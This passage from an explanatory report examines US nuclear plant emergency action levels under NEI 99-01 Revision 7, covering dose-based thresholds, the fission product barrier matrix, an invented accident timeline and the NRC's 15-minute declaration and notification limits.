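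Because of these deletions, outsiders hear later, or not at all, about some of the early signs of trouble that the Unusual Event class was meant to catch. Revision 6 described several of the deleted conditions, including the loss of control room readings, as precursors to more significant events. Deleting the loss of readings is harder to defend than most of the other deletions, because a crew without a vital reading may also fail to notice that the plant has crossed the next threshold. However, Revision 7 still requires an Alert if the readings disappear during an automatic shutdown or while emergency cooling is starting.

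The threshold for leaks in a hot reactor worked only if the crew knew there was a leak. The crew at Three Mile Island did not, so that accident is not a good reason to keep the threshold. Revision 7 has a better safeguard for pressurized water reactors, which treats the coolant system barrier as lost once the coolant is no longer safely below its boiling point. Operators can see this without having found the leak.

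NEI often cites operating experience to justify its changes, but its summary does not include figures on how often the deleted events occurred or how often they led to something worse. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how much early warning the deletions will remove.

### Correcting faults between revisions

Twelve years passed between Revisions 6 and 7, which is too long to wait for a correction. Between revisions, plant staff and NEI can raise a problem by sending the NRC an emergency preparedness frequently asked question (EPFAQ), usually with a proposed answer. Later revisions incorporate the answers. NEI's *Methodology for Development of Emergency Action Levels* (2008; Revision 5) incorporated questions from plants that had been converting to Revision 4. Revision 7 used a 2015 EPFAQ to clarify which backup power sources count when a plant loses AC power.

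Revision 7 soon needed a correction. In EPFAQ 26-01, dated June 10, 2026, Young raised a problem with the Site Area Emergency for a reactor that will not shut down. The problem affects boiling water reactors, in which the coolant boils inside the reactor vessel. One sign that the core of such a reactor lacks cooling is that operators cannot keep the water above a certain level. Below that level, the covered part of the fuel may no longer produce enough steam to keep the metal tubes around the uncovered part under 1,500°F.

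The emergency procedures for these reactors contain a second test, based on the flow of steam through the core. If the flow is high enough, the tubes stay below 1,500°F even when the water does not cover all the fuel. The developer notes for the EAL omit this test. A core could therefore count as adequately cooled under the emergency procedures while the EAL required a Site Area Emergency because the water was too low.

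Young proposed applying this part of the EAL only if operators could maintain neither the water level nor the steam flow. He classed the change as a "difference", the NRC's term for a change in wording that doesn't change the meaning of the approved scheme. A "deviation" would change the meaning and could put the same event in a different class.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because when water is low but steam flow is sufficient, the new wording may not lead to a declaration as the existing wording does. Young argues that the approved basis was always about inadequate cooling, and that water level was an incomplete way to detect it. The June document still listed the NRC's response as "TBD" (to be determined).

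## Thresholds set from projected radiation doses offsite

Most EALs describe the state of the plant, but a group in Category A is based on the radiation dose that a release could give people offsite. The threshold for a General Emergency is 1,000 millirem (1 rem), the lower end of the range at which the EPA advises protecting the public. The threshold is 100 millirem for a Site Area Emergency and 10 millirem for an Alert. NEI kept these figures in Revision 7.

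| Class | Share of 1 rem | Whole-body dose above | Thyroid dose above | Field reading above, if likely to last an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1 percent | 10 millirem | 50 millirem | 10 milliroentgens per hour |
| Site Area Emergency | 10 percent | 100 millirem | 500 millirem | 100 milliroentgens per hour |
| General Emergency | 100 percent | 1,000 millirem | 5,000 millirem | 1,000 milliroentgens per hour |

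The whole-body dose combines the dose from radiation outside the body with the dose from inhaled material. The thyroid has its own figures because it absorbs radioactive iodine, which a damaged reactor can release. The roentgen is an older unit for gamma radiation in air, and one milliroentgen gives a person roughly one millirem, so an hour at the rate in the last column delivers about the whole-body dose in the same row.

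### How the EPA arrived at 1 rem

The EPA's *PAG Manual* (2017) summarizes the reasoning, which the agency first set out in full in 1992. The EPA assumed that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 0.0003 per rem, with no safe level. At that rate, a dose of 0.5 rem carries a risk of between 1 and 2 in 10,000. For routine operations, the EPA accepts lifetime risks of between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 from a single source. It judged that an emergency could justify up to ten times that risk.

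The agency also compared the cost of evacuation with what it considered acceptable to spend on preventing a death from other pollutants. This gave an upper limit between 0.5 and 5 rem, depending largely on how much it was willing to spend. The lower limit was 0.03 rem, because below that dose the risk of dying in traffic during an evacuation would exceed the risk from the radiation.

The EPA chose 0.5 rem as the dose worth avoiding, and called this a subjective judgment. It estimated that evacuation, compared with staying indoors, avoids only about half of the projected dose, so it set the guide at a projected dose of 1 rem. The range extends to 5 rem to allow for conditions that make evacuation harder, such as severe weather. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-72*, the EPA was already stressing that evacuation should normally start at 1 rem.

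The EPA does not want officials to treat its guides as strict limits or as a line between safe and unsafe conditions. In the General Emergency threshold, the same number is a strict limit for the shift manager, but not for the officials who decide how to protect people.

### Three routes to a declaration

A plant can cross one of these thresholds in three ways, and any one of them is enough.

The quickest method uses the monitors on the vents and stacks through which air leaves the plant. The owner calculates in advance which reading corresponds to each dose, and the crew compares the current reading with it. The reading has to stay above the threshold for 15 minutes. If the crew has stopped the flow past the monitor by closing off the release path, the reading no longer counts.

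The second route is a dose assessment. Staff combine an estimate of the release with the actual weather to project the dose at a "receptor point", the location that the owner uses to separate onsite from offsite doses. The NRC's own software for this, RASCAL, adds up the dose from inhaled material, the passing cloud and material on the ground. The NRC's *RASCAL 4* covers several ways of estimating the release, including from how long the core has been uncovered and from the radiation level inside containment. Staff can therefore project a dose before much radioactive material has reached a vent.

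The third way to meet the threshold is by field measurement. A team at or beyond the receptor point takes a reading with the detector's window closed, which blocks beta radiation and leaves the gamma rays that affect the whole body. The team can also collect samples, and the threshold is met if analysis shows that breathing the air for an hour would give the thyroid dose in the table. Field teams can detect a release that escaped through an unmonitored path.

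A team can't measure everywhere, so the EPA gives a rough formula for estimating the dose rate farther downwind:

D₂ = D₁ × (R₁/R₂)^y

Here D₁ is the rate the team measured at distance R₁, and D₂ is the rate at distance R₂. The exponent y is 2 in light wind and strong sun, 1.5 in stronger wind, and 1 in light wind at night. If a team measures 100 milliroentgens per hour one mile from the plant, the formula gives about 6 at four miles in light wind and strong sun, but 25 in light wind at night. The EPA calls this method risky because a plume may pass above the team and reach the ground farther away.

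### From a dose to a monitor reading

For the first route, the owner has to work backward from a dose to a reading. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness Frequently Asked Question (EPFAQ)* 2017-001 lists the inputs, and the formula follows from what happens to the radioactive material as it leaves the plant.

The concentration of radioactive material in the vent (C) multiplied by the flow of air (F) gives the amount released each second. The dispersion factor, written χ/Q, converts that amount into a concentration in the air at the receptor point. A dose conversion factor (DCF) converts the concentration into a dose per hour, and the exposure time (t) converts that into a total dose (D):

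D = C × F × (χ/Q) × DCF × t

The owner knows the dose for each class and needs the concentration, so the formula becomes:

C = D / (F × (χ/Q) × DCF × t)

The values below are round numbers for illustration and do not come from a real plant.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Dose for a General Emergency, D | 1,000 millirem |
| Vent flow, F | 50 cubic meters per second |
| Dispersion factor, χ/Q | 0.0001 seconds per cubic meter |
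| Dose conversion factor, DCF | 1,000,000 millirem per hour for each curie per cubic meter |
| Exposure time, t | 1 hour |

The four inputs in the denominator multiply to 5,000, and 1,000 divided by 5,000 is 0.2. This plant would have to declare a General Emergency if a vent reading stayed above 0.2 curies per cubic meter for 15 minutes. The NRC wants owners to assume the same weather and the same mix of radioactive materials for all three classes, so the thresholds for a Site Area Emergency and an Alert would be 0.02 and 0.002 curies per cubic meter.

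The one-hour exposure is much shorter than the four days over which the EPA counts the dose. If the reading in the example stayed at 0.2 for five hours, a person at the receptor point would receive 5,000 millirem.

The calculated reading may also be higher than the monitor can measure. In that case, the owner might set the threshold at 90 to 95 percent of the monitor's highest accurate reading. If the calculated reading exceeds the highest accurate reading by more than about 10 percent, the owner may leave the monitor out and find another threshold.

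The NRC's instructions appear to contain an error. In the note on the Alert, the NRC tells owners to calculate monitor readings for 1,000 millirem, although the Alert threshold is 10 millirem. An owner who followed the note would set the Alert reading a hundred times too high, at the same level as the General Emergency. Owners also have to check that the readings rise from one class to the next, which should expose the error.

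### When the weather differs from the assumption

The dispersion factor depends on wind and turbulence, which can change within hours. Light wind on a clear night keeps a plume concentrated, while sun and stronger wind spread it out. The next table shows how a tenfold increase or decrease in the factor affects the dose at the example plant when the monitor reads just above 0.2.

| Actual dispersion factor | Dose in one hour | Class that the dose calls for |
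|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (material spreads more) | Just over 100 millirem | Site Area Emergency |
| 0.0001 (as assumed) | Just over 1,000 millirem | General Emergency |
| 0.001 (material spreads less) | Just over 10,000 millirem | General Emergency |

In the first case, the monitor reading alone would trigger a General Emergency at a tenth of the intended dose. The opposite error is more dangerous. With a dispersion factor of 0.001, a reading of 0.05 would call for only a Site Area Emergency, but people at the receptor point could receive 2,500 millirem in an hour.

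A dose assessment based on actual conditions takes precedence over the precalculated readings. The crew uses the readings for classification only until the assessment is available. In Revision 7, NEI added the explanation that the readings depend on an assumed release and assumed weather, so the real dose may be higher or lower.

A field reading above 1,000 milliroentgens per hour that is likely to last an hour calls for a General Emergency even if the dose assessment software has projected a lower dose. This makes sense because, according to the EPA, projections remain uncertain until field measurements confirm them.

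Giving precedence to the assessment means that a mistake in it could override a correct monitor reading. Staff must choose or check several inputs to the assessment during an accident, whereas a precalculated reading requires no decisions from the crew. NEI also added a section to Revision 7 about past problems with the instruments that support dose projections, and told owners to verify that staff calibrate and maintain them.

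### What a common dose achieves

Because the thresholds are doses, a General Emergency declared for a release means about the same projected harm at every plant, whatever the size of the reactor or the cause of the accident. The 1979 draft's limits in curies could not provide this consistency. The projected harm still varies somewhat because owners choose receptor points at different distances from the release.

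Dose thresholds also cover accidents that don't fit the pattern of failing barriers around a reactor core. NEI's examples are an accident in a used-fuel pool and normal leakage from containment after a coolant pipe breaks. In many of the accidents that owners analyze when designing a plant, the amount released distinguishes serious events from minor ones better than the number of damaged barriers does.

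The main weakness of these thresholds is that they respond late. NEI expects a plant to cross them at the same time as it loses one or more barriers, or shortly afterward, so the barrier thresholds usually give the earlier signal. The delay matters because people who evacuate before the plume arrives can avoid the whole dose. The EPA says some accidents could begin releasing material within half an hour, while others would take days. It therefore recommends that plants base their first notifications and advice to officials on conditions inside the plant, then refine that advice with dose projections.

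The monitor thresholds also depend on an assumed mix of radioactive materials. If the actual mix gives three times the assumed dose per curie, people receive three times the expected dose at the same reading. A dose assessment can correct for the difference only if staff have a better estimate of the mix, which may require a sample.

### The thyroid dose and the 2017 manual

In its 2017 manual, the EPA dropped the separate thyroid dose of 5 rem as a reason to evacuate or shelter. It wanted a simpler guide and argued that the whole-body dose covered the thyroid well enough. It kept a thyroid dose for decisions about potassium iodide, which limits how much radioactive iodine the thyroid absorbs. Officials should consider giving it out if they project more than 5 rem to a child's thyroid.

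The NRC told plants that the manual was not a regulation and that programs based on the 1992 version remained acceptable. It advised owners to consider removing the thyroid thresholds from their EALs if the state and local authorities around the plant adopted the new guidance. The NRC classed this change as a "difference", so it should not make the emergency plan less effective, but each owner still had to evaluate its own change. Plants did not need new EALs for potassium iodide or for the manual's new guide on drinking water.

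The manual also adopted a newer method of calculating doses. The NRC did not require plants to switch, but recommended that they compare their software with the state's and find out why the results differed. Otherwise, two conflicting projections could delay protective actions during an accident.

Revision 7 still includes the thyroid thresholds, so some plants may have them and others may not. The difference would matter most in a release that was almost entirely iodine. Under the newer method, 5 percent of the thyroid dose counts toward the whole-body dose, so 5,000 millirem to the thyroid adds 250 millirem to the whole-body dose. A plant with the thyroid threshold would then be at the threshold for a General Emergency, while a plant without it would be well within the range for a Site Area Emergency. The EPA's argument that the whole-body dose is enough therefore depends on other radioactive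 materials escaping along with the iodine.

### The dispute over low doses

The 1 rem guide depends on the EPA's estimate of cancer risk at low doses, which is still in dispute. In May 2025, an executive order told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework* (Kriha, Hill and Craddock, 2026) reports that the NRC concluded current evidence does not support setting a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. The NRC's July 2026 proposal keeps the linear model but drops the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which the industry considered too subjective.

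Other critics think the proposal allows too much radiation. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, estimates in *CBG Comments on NRC Proposed Rule* (2026) that if 100 workers each received 25 rem over five years, three would get cancer as a result. That is 0.0012 cancers per rem, four times the EPA's figure, although the EPA counted only deaths. The group also estimates that one worker in 20 would get cancer after 35 years at the limit. At 5 rem a year, that implies only about 0.0003 cancers per rem, so the two estimates do not agree.

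If the true risk were twice the EPA's estimate, keeping the same acceptable risk would mean halving the guide to 0.5 rem. The General Emergency reading at the example plant would then fall from 0.2 to 0.1 curies per cubic meter. That change is much smaller than the tenfold error the weather can cause.

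## The fission product barrier matrix

The thresholds in Category F usually give an earlier warning than the dose thresholds because they depend on the barriers that hold the radioactive material in: the fuel cladding, the reactor coolant system and containment. Each barrier is either intact, potentially lost (still holding, but under conditions that could make it fail) or lost (no longer holding). The crew works out the state of each barrier from instruments inside the plant, and the combination of states determines the emergency class.

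### Why the barriers give early warning

Fission products usually take time to get past all three barriers. Cooling fails, the fuel overheats, and the core then produces much of the steam and hydrogen that could break containment. Instruments in the plant can detect each of these steps, but a detector outside the site shows nothing unusual until fission products have escaped the last barrier.

Once the cladding and the coolant system have failed, containment holds a large amount of radioactive material and enough energy to push it out. A dose projection at that point may be based only on the small leakage that the building's design allows, and so support no more than a Site Area Emergency, while the barrier thresholds can already require a General Emergency. In a 2022 draft of Revision 7, NEI explained that this difference is deliberate. Its review of risk studies had found that whether containment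 will hold after severe core damage may be hard to predict, so an intact containment is not enough reason to stay at a Site Area Emergency.

Barrier states show that a large release has become possible, but not that it will happen. At Three Mile Island the first two barriers failed badly, yet containment held well enough that the accident caused no real harm offsite. A plant in the same state today would probably have to declare a General Emergency, and some people might evacuate unnecessarily. The scheme accepts that risk because waiting for proof of a release could leave people no time to escape.

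### Signs of a failing barrier

The matrix has a loss column and a potential-loss column for each barrier. The table condenses the Revision 7 thresholds for a pressurized water reactor. In this type of reactor, high pressure keeps the coolant liquid as it carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There it flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine.

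| Barrier | Loss | Potential loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cladding | Coolant leaves the core at more than about 1,200°F; or water in the reactor vessel stays below a set level for a set time with no injection; or radioactivity in the coolant or containment corresponds to 2 percent failed cladding | Coolant leaves the core at more than about 700°F; or water stays below a set level for 15 minutes with no injection; or the steam generators cannot remove enough heat |
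| Reactor coolant system | The coolant is no longer safely below its boiling point; or containment radiation passes a lower set value while the pressurizer level falls uncontrollably | A leak requires emergency injection of water; or the system cools so fast under pressure that the metal is at risk; or the steam generators cannot remove enough heat |
| Containment | A leaking steam generator is also releasing steam outside containment; or coolant is leaking outside containment; or air from containment has an open path out that the crew cannot close | Pressure exceeds the building's design limit; or the gas inside could burn; or efforts to restore core cooling fail for 15 minutes; or radiation corresponds to 20 percent failed cladding |

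A barrier counts as lost or potentially lost when any one entry for that state is met. The emergency director can also make either judgment from other evidence.

Plants set their own values, but they all use the same reasoning. At around 700°F, superheated steam can form in the core and heat can begin to damage the cladding. At 1,200°F, the steam is far above its boiling point. For radioactivity in the coolant, NEI originally used a concentration equivalent to 300 microcuries of iodine-131 per gram. This is higher than the brief rises in iodine that plants expect and corresponds to damage in roughly 2 to 5 percent of the cladding. Revision 7 uses the 2 percent figure directly because most plants' tools for assessing core damage work in percentages.

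The 20 percent figure comes from NUREG-1228, an NRC study of severe accidents, which found that about a fifth of the cladding must fail before a release can be large enough to require protective action offsite. NEI treats containment as potentially lost at that point even if nothing is wrong with the building. This prevents a crew from staying at a Site Area Emergency with a badly damaged core just because containment still looks sound.

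Design pressure varies with the type of containment. NEI gives 45 pounds per square inch or more for large buildings, and 12 to 15 for smaller ones that use ice to condense steam. Under Revision 6, any pressurized water reactor met a threshold for potential loss of containment if pressure was high and the building's cooling systems were not working properly for 15 minutes. Revision 7 applies this threshold only to plants that use ice this way, which depend on those systems to prevent an early failure.

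The thresholds for leaks have also become less strict. Under Revision 6, the coolant system counted as potentially lost when a leak forced the crew to start a standby pump, or alternatively when the leak reached about 50 gallons a minute. It counted as lost when the leak required emergency injection. In Revision 7, NEI made the need for injection only a potential loss, which it considered closer to the risk level of an Alert. NEI also removed the Unusual Event for leaks, so a leak that a standby pump can handle has gone from an Alert to no emergency, unless it meets some other threshold.

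### From barrier states to an emergency class

NEI 99-01 sets out the combination rules as three initiating conditions, which the 2022 draft of Revision 7 keeps unchanged.

| Code | Class | Initiating condition |
|---|---|---|
| FA1 | Alert | The cladding or the coolant system is lost or potentially lost |
| FS1 | Site Area Emergency | Any two of the three barriers are each lost or potentially lost |
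| FG1 | General Emergency | Any two barriers are lost, and the remaining one is lost or potentially lost |

Each of the three barriers can be intact, potentially lost or lost, which makes 27 combinations. Four of them lead to an Alert, 16 to a Site Area Emergency and four to a General Emergency. The other three do not lead to any emergency class: all barriers intact, only containment potentially lost, and only containment lost.

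A General Emergency requires that at least two barriers actually be lost. The plant is still in a Site Area Emergency if all three barriers are potentially lost, or if one is lost and the other two are potentially lost. The danger varies widely within that class, so NEI tells decision-makers to track how close the plant is to a General Emergency. If the cladding and coolant system are both lost, staff should check containment frequently, because any potential loss there would raise the class. If both are only potentially lost, the director can be more confident that there is no immediate need to escalate.

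In the barrier matrix, a damaged core and a leaking coolant system are each an Alert alone, but together they are a Site Area Emergency because radioactive material can escape from both. Elsewhere in the scheme, several problems of the same class do not raise the classification, so two separate Alerts are still classified as an Alert.

NEI gives containment less weight than the cladding and coolant system, and uses it only to raise an Alert to a higher class. This makes sense because a hole in containment releases little while the fuel and coolant system are sound. Failed cladding releases fission products into the coolant, and a coolant leak can lead to overheated fuel, so either one brings a release closer. But once an accident has started, the state of containment can immediately change the class. A burst steam generator tube that requires emergency injection is an Alert, but it becomes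 a Site Area Emergency if that steam generator also has a valve stuck open to the outside air.

### An accident minute by minute

The following accident is invented. It takes place at full power in a pressurized water reactor that uses Revision 7. The classes are those that would apply if the crew recognized each condition immediately.

| Minute | Event | Cladding | Coolant system | Containment | Class |
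|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A pipe inside containment starts to leak | Intact | Intact | Intact | None |
| 6 | The leak outpaces the normal pumps, and emergency injection starts | Intact | Potential loss | Intact | Alert |
| 25 | The injection pumps fail | Intact | Potential loss | Intact | Alert |
| 40 | The coolant reaches its boiling point | Intact | Loss | Intact | Alert |
| 62 | Temperature at the core exit passes 700°F | Potential loss | Loss | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
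| 78 | The temperature passes 1,200°F, and the crew begins a procedure to restore cooling | Loss | Loss | Intact | Site Area Emergency |
| 86 | The temperature is still rising, and the crew finds that no pump will be ready in time | Loss | Loss | Potential loss | General Emergency |
| 110 | A steam generator tube bursts, and a valve on its steam line sticks open outside containment | Loss | Loss | Loss | General Emergency |
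| 125 | The projected dose offsite passes 1,000 millirem | Loss | Loss | Loss | General Emergency |

The event at minute 110 is a containment bypass. Radioactive material passes through the burst tube into the steam line and leaves through the stuck valve, with no hole in the building. The General Emergency comes 24 minutes before the bypass and 39 minutes before the dose threshold.

Suppose staff run a dose assessment at minute 90. Counting only normal leakage from containment, they project 150 millirem, which is in the range for a Site Area Emergency. Their calculation may be correct for the leakage they assume, but it does not predict the bypass 20 minutes later.

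The order of failures also matters. If the burst tube had been the original leak, with the steam valve stuck open from the start, containment would have been lost by minute 6 and the plant would have gone straight to a Site Area Emergency. It would have reached a General Emergency at minute 62 rather than at minute 86, because that is when heat first threatened the cladding.

### One cause, several barriers

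The failures of the three barriers are related. Overheated fuel can melt through the reactor vessel and then threaten containment, and a loss of cooling can damage the cladding while raising the pressure until the coolant system loses water. Treating the failures as unrelated would therefore understate the chance of losing all three barriers. For example, if each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing in an accident, that assumption would put the chance of all three failing at one in a million.

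The matrix lists some conditions under more than one barrier. If the steam generators cannot remove enough heat, for example, both the cladding and the coolant system are potentially lost, so the plant goes directly to a Site Area Emergency and the crew doesn't have to wait for a second instrument to confirm a second problem.

The drawback is that one wrong reading can also make several barriers appear lost or potentially lost. Under Revision 6, the containment radiation monitor had a threshold for each barrier. A reading above the lowest threshold meant that the coolant system was lost, one above the middle threshold meant that the cladding was lost too, and one above the highest meant that containment was also potentially lost. A single false reading above the highest threshold would have met the conditions for a General Emergency. Crews have to check that a reading is valid before they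 use it, but these thresholds had no second condition.

NEI partly fixed this in Revision 7. The monitors can pick up radiation from nearby pipes even when nothing is leaking, so a high reading now counts as a loss of the coolant system only if there is also an uncontrolled fall in the pressurizer level. Without that fall, a false reading above the highest threshold leads to a Site Area Emergency at most.

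The added condition would not have worked at Three Mile Island, where the pressurizer level stayed high, although the boiling-point threshold would have covered that accident. Requiring a second condition makes false alarms less likely, but it can cause a real loss to be missed unless the plant has another way to detect it.

### Missing and indirect readings

No gauge directly shows whether the cladding is intact. Temperature sensors above the core are among the best substitutes, but they have to work in the heat of the accident. Revision 7 therefore adds a separate test for losing the cladding, based on low water in the reactor vessel with no injection. The level gauges at some plants do not cover the full height of the core. The time without injection helps make up for this, because the uncovered fuel keeps heating up. At reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, NEI counts the cladding as potentially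 lost after 15 minutes of low water in a main coolant pipe and lost after 60 minutes.

A coolant sample can show fuel damage more directly. But collecting and analyzing highly radioactive coolant could take several hours, so NEI includes sampling only as a backup.

Radiation monitors respond faster, but staff have to infer the damage from the readings. The plant calculates each threshold as if all the coolant had escaped into containment at once. If only part of it has escaped, the same damage produces a lower reading. NEI added a warning to Revision 7 that the actual damage could be higher or lower than the percentage used to calculate the threshold.

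A reading that does not change can be a useful sign. If the reactor is losing coolant but water level, pressure, temperature and radiation inside containment do not rise, the coolant may be escaping outside containment. Rising water levels or temperatures in a neighboring building would support that conclusion. Containment pressure is a less reliable sign, since containment can leak without a noticeable drop in pressure. NEI leaves this assessment to the emergency director's judgment because measuring the leak rate during an accident is difficult.

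The hardest case is a barrier that the crew cannot monitor at all, which can happen when power fails, as it did at Fukushima. One such case at boiling water reactors is when operators cannot determine the water level in the reactor vessel. They must then treat the cladding as potentially lost and the coolant system as lost, which puts the plant in a Site Area Emergency.

For other missing readings, and at pressurized water reactors generally, the director should only "consider" whether a barrier that nobody can monitor is potentially lost. This avoids raising the emergency class over one broken gauge when other instruments still show the plant's condition clearly. But it also allows delay when several instruments fail together, and a crew without them may find it especially hard to judge what to do.

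### Declaring before a barrier fails

The emergency director can sometimes classify an event before a barrier fails. Under Revision 6, if the director judges that the plant will soon cross a threshold whatever the crew does, the director should classify the event as if the plant had already crossed it. Several barrier thresholds apply the same idea to particular situations.

In the invented accident, the crew had up to 15 minutes from minute 78 to see whether its procedure was restoring core cooling. A falling temperature or a rising water level would have shown that it was working. NEI allows this time because studies of severe accidents found that such procedures can often stop core damage, and that containment is then very unlikely to fail. But the director should escalate as soon as it is clear that the procedure will not work. This was clear at minute 86, so waiting until minute 93 would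 have wasted seven minutes.

Boiling water reactors have a similar rule for low water. The plant crosses the threshold as soon as it is apparent that operators cannot restore the water level to above the top of the fuel, even if they are still trying. A drop below the top of the fuel does not cross the threshold immediately, because operators may be able to raise the level by lowering the pressure and using other pumps.

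A deliberate release can also count as a lost barrier. Some plants have procedures for venting containment to keep it from bursting. NEI wanted owners of pressurized water reactors with such procedures to treat containment as lost once venting was imminent. The building may be undamaged, and venting may be the safest choice, but radioactive material is about to reach the outside air. Filters do not change the classification, because they do not stop radioactive gases such as xenon and krypton and may clog or become too wet to work.

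All these rules depend on a forecast. If the director concludes that a pump won't start and it starts soon afterward, the public could be evacuated unnecessarily. If the director expects the pump to start and it doesn't, people could still be at home when the plume arrives.

### Using both sets of thresholds

The dose thresholds can reveal a failure that the matrix misses. Suppose the cladding and coolant system are lost but all the containment readings look normal. Under the matrix, this is a Site Area Emergency. If a field team then measures 1,200 milliroentgens per hour beyond the site boundary and expects that rate to last an hour, the plant must declare a General Emergency. The crew also learns from the measurement that containment is leaking more than they thought, or that material is escaping by another route.

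NEI tells plants to evaluate the barriers and the dose assessment together during a release, and the higher of the two resulting emergency classes applies. Some newer reactors lack a conventional containment and need different barrier thresholds.

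## The fifteen-minute limits on declaring and notifying

A threshold gives early warning only if people act on it quickly. Several steps come between an instrument reading in the control room and a siren in a nearby town, and federal rules set a time limit for each.

| Step | Clock starts when | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | Signs that it has crossed an EAL become available to plant operators | 15 minutes |
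| The plant notifies state and local authorities | It declares | 15 minutes |
| The plant notifies the NRC | It declares | An hour at most, and straight after the state and local calls |
| Authorities alert the public, if the danger is urgent | The plant notifies them | About 15 minutes |

The one-hour limit for notifying the NRC comes from a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.72, and the agency expects a faster call in an attack. The other times are in Appendix E. The time for alerting the public is a design goal for the sirens and other equipment, and in most emergencies officials would have much longer to decide whether to use them.

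Appendix E, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, requires the plant's owner to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency "within 15 minutes after the availability of indications to plant operators". Staff must also declare the emergency "as soon as possible" once they have identified the right class. A crew that settles on a class in four minutes must therefore declare then, even though eleven minutes remain.

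If everyone used all the time allowed, the public would get the warning 45 minutes after the first indication. In the fastest accidents, a release could begin within half an hour, so the warning would come in time only if the plant and the authorities acted faster than the limits require.

### When the clock starts

The 15 minutes for a declaration start when the information reaches a "plant operator", even if nobody understands it yet. The NRC (2011), explaining the rule that made this limit binding, counted instrument readings, alarms, computer displays and spoken reports as information. A "plant operator" here means anyone on the staff with the training and experience to judge whether a reading is valid and compare it with the EALs, even if they have no operator's license or are outside the control room. Chemists, radiation technicians and guards do not count, because their job is to report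 problems rather than assess them. If a guard sees smoke, the clock starts when the guard's call reaches the control room.

If a reading meets an emergency action level, the fifteen-minute limit for declaring an emergency still applies even when operators explain the reading wrongly, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the hot drain pipe.

One commenter on the draft rule wanted the clock to start only when the information reached the shift's supervisors. The NRC refused, because that would set no limit on how long the information could take to get from the operator who saw the reading to the person who classifies the emergency. Plant owners have to fit that delay into the 15 minutes, even if managers are classifying from a distant building.

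A few EALs depend on an analysis, such as a dose assessment or a chemical sample. For these, the clock starts when a result shows that the plant has crossed the threshold. Checking whether an alarm is genuine is not such an analysis, so the time it takes counts toward the 15 minutes. A slow laboratory could therefore delay a declaration for hours without breaking the limit. The NRC expects owners to do these analyses with reasonable urgency and to keep the necessary experts on shift, but it sets no deadline.

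### Thresholds with their own duration

When an EAL requires a condition to last 15 minutes, that period runs at the same time as the crew's 15 minutes to declare, so the crew does not get another 15 minutes afterward. NRC staff explained this in November 2011 guidance, using an EAL for a fire still burning 15 minutes after detection. The clock times below are invented.

| Time | Event | Effect |
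|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | A fire alarm sounds in the control room | The duration in the EAL and the time for declaring both start |
| 2:04 | A worker at the scene confirms the fire | Neither period restarts, because the fire was burning by 2:00 |
| 2:05 | The fire brigade reports that it cannot put the fire out in time | The emergency director may declare now |
| 2:15 | The fire is still burning | The plant has crossed the EAL, and the director must declare at the first opportunity |
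| 2:16 | The director finishes a call with the fire brigade and declares | The time for notifying state and local authorities starts, as does the hour for the NRC |
| 2:31 | | Latest time to notify state and local authorities |
| 3:16 | | Latest time to notify the NRC |

If the periods ran one after the other, the crew could wait until 2:30 to declare, and the counties might not hear until 2:45. By 2:15 the crew has already had time to check the alarm and find the right EAL, so there is nothing left to assess. If the brigade puts the fire out at 2:12, this EAL does not apply.

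The NRC encourages the director to declare at 2:05, but an owner that waited until 2:15 would not have broken the federal rule. NEI goes slightly further and tells directors not to wait. Following its advice would give the counties up to ten more minutes.

### What the crew does in that time

Control room operators are the first to classify an event, probably with little help and possibly while trying to stabilize the reactor. They begin by checking that the indication is valid.

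The shift manager then checks the wallboard for the highest class whose EAL the plant has met. NEI suggests that some plants may want two wallboards, one for a reactor that is hot or running and one for cold shutdown and refueling. At many plants, a second qualified person checks the shift manager's choice. The NRC's draft rule could have been read as requiring the crew to declare an emergency based on the first EAL they identified, even if the plant also met one for a higher class. The agency changed the wording after a commenter pointed this out.

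Next, the shift manager declares the emergency class and someone records the time, because the time limit for notifying the authorities starts then. A communicator fills in a standard form with the class, the reason for it, whether radioactive material is escaping, and any advice on protecting the public. Once the shift manager approves the form, the communicator sends it to the state and counties, which have an agreed way to confirm that it is genuine.

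An industry commenter wanted each owner's procedure to define when an emergency counts as declared. The NRC objected that the procedure might not comply with the rule. An owner that adds another check before declaring an emergency therefore has to fit that check into the same 15 minutes.

A busy crew may also forget to classify the event at all. NEI suggests adding reminders to the procedures operators already use for alarms and leaks, so they do not have to rely on memory under stress.

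### From guidance to a binding limit

The NRC expected prompt declarations long before it wrote a deadline into its rules. In 1985 it warned plant owners about two emergencies in which the declaration or the notifications came much too late. In 1995, after more delays in real events and exercises, it told its staff to treat 15 minutes as a reasonable goal, reasoning that a delay of that length would hardly affect the response. The NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2009), which proposed the binding limit, acknowledged that the goal was only a guideline for judging an owner's performance.

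Plants did well at meeting this goal in drills, but between 2000 and 2009 the NRC found 13 real emergencies that owners had declared late or not at all. All were Unusual Events or Alerts, and none required action to protect the public. One commenter thought this was too little evidence for a new rule. The NRC replied that the number mattered less than the causes, such as poor procedures and too few staff, which owners could have prevented. The same weaknesses could delay a declaration in a worse accident. Guidance and a voluntary performance measure had not solved the problem, so the agency put the limit into Appendix E in 2011. It also gave its inspectors criteria for judging all plants the same way.

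By 2011, staffing had been a known problem for two decades. In June 1991 one plant had a fire, lost power from the grid and shut down automatically. The shift struggled to classify the event while also staffing the fire brigade, and the shortage of people contributed to the late declaration of an Unusual Event. The 2011 rule requires owners to show that staff with emergency tasks have no other duties that would keep them from doing those tasks on time.

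The rule also forbids owners to use the 15 minutes as a "grace period" in which to repair the plant and avoid declaring. The crew may work on the fault while classifying it, but may not delay the declaration to see whether the repair works. Waiting is tempting because a declaration brings calls to public officials and attention from inspectors, and a crew can fix some faults in ten minutes. But if the repair fails, people outside the plant have lost ten minutes in which to prepare.

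### Speed against certainty

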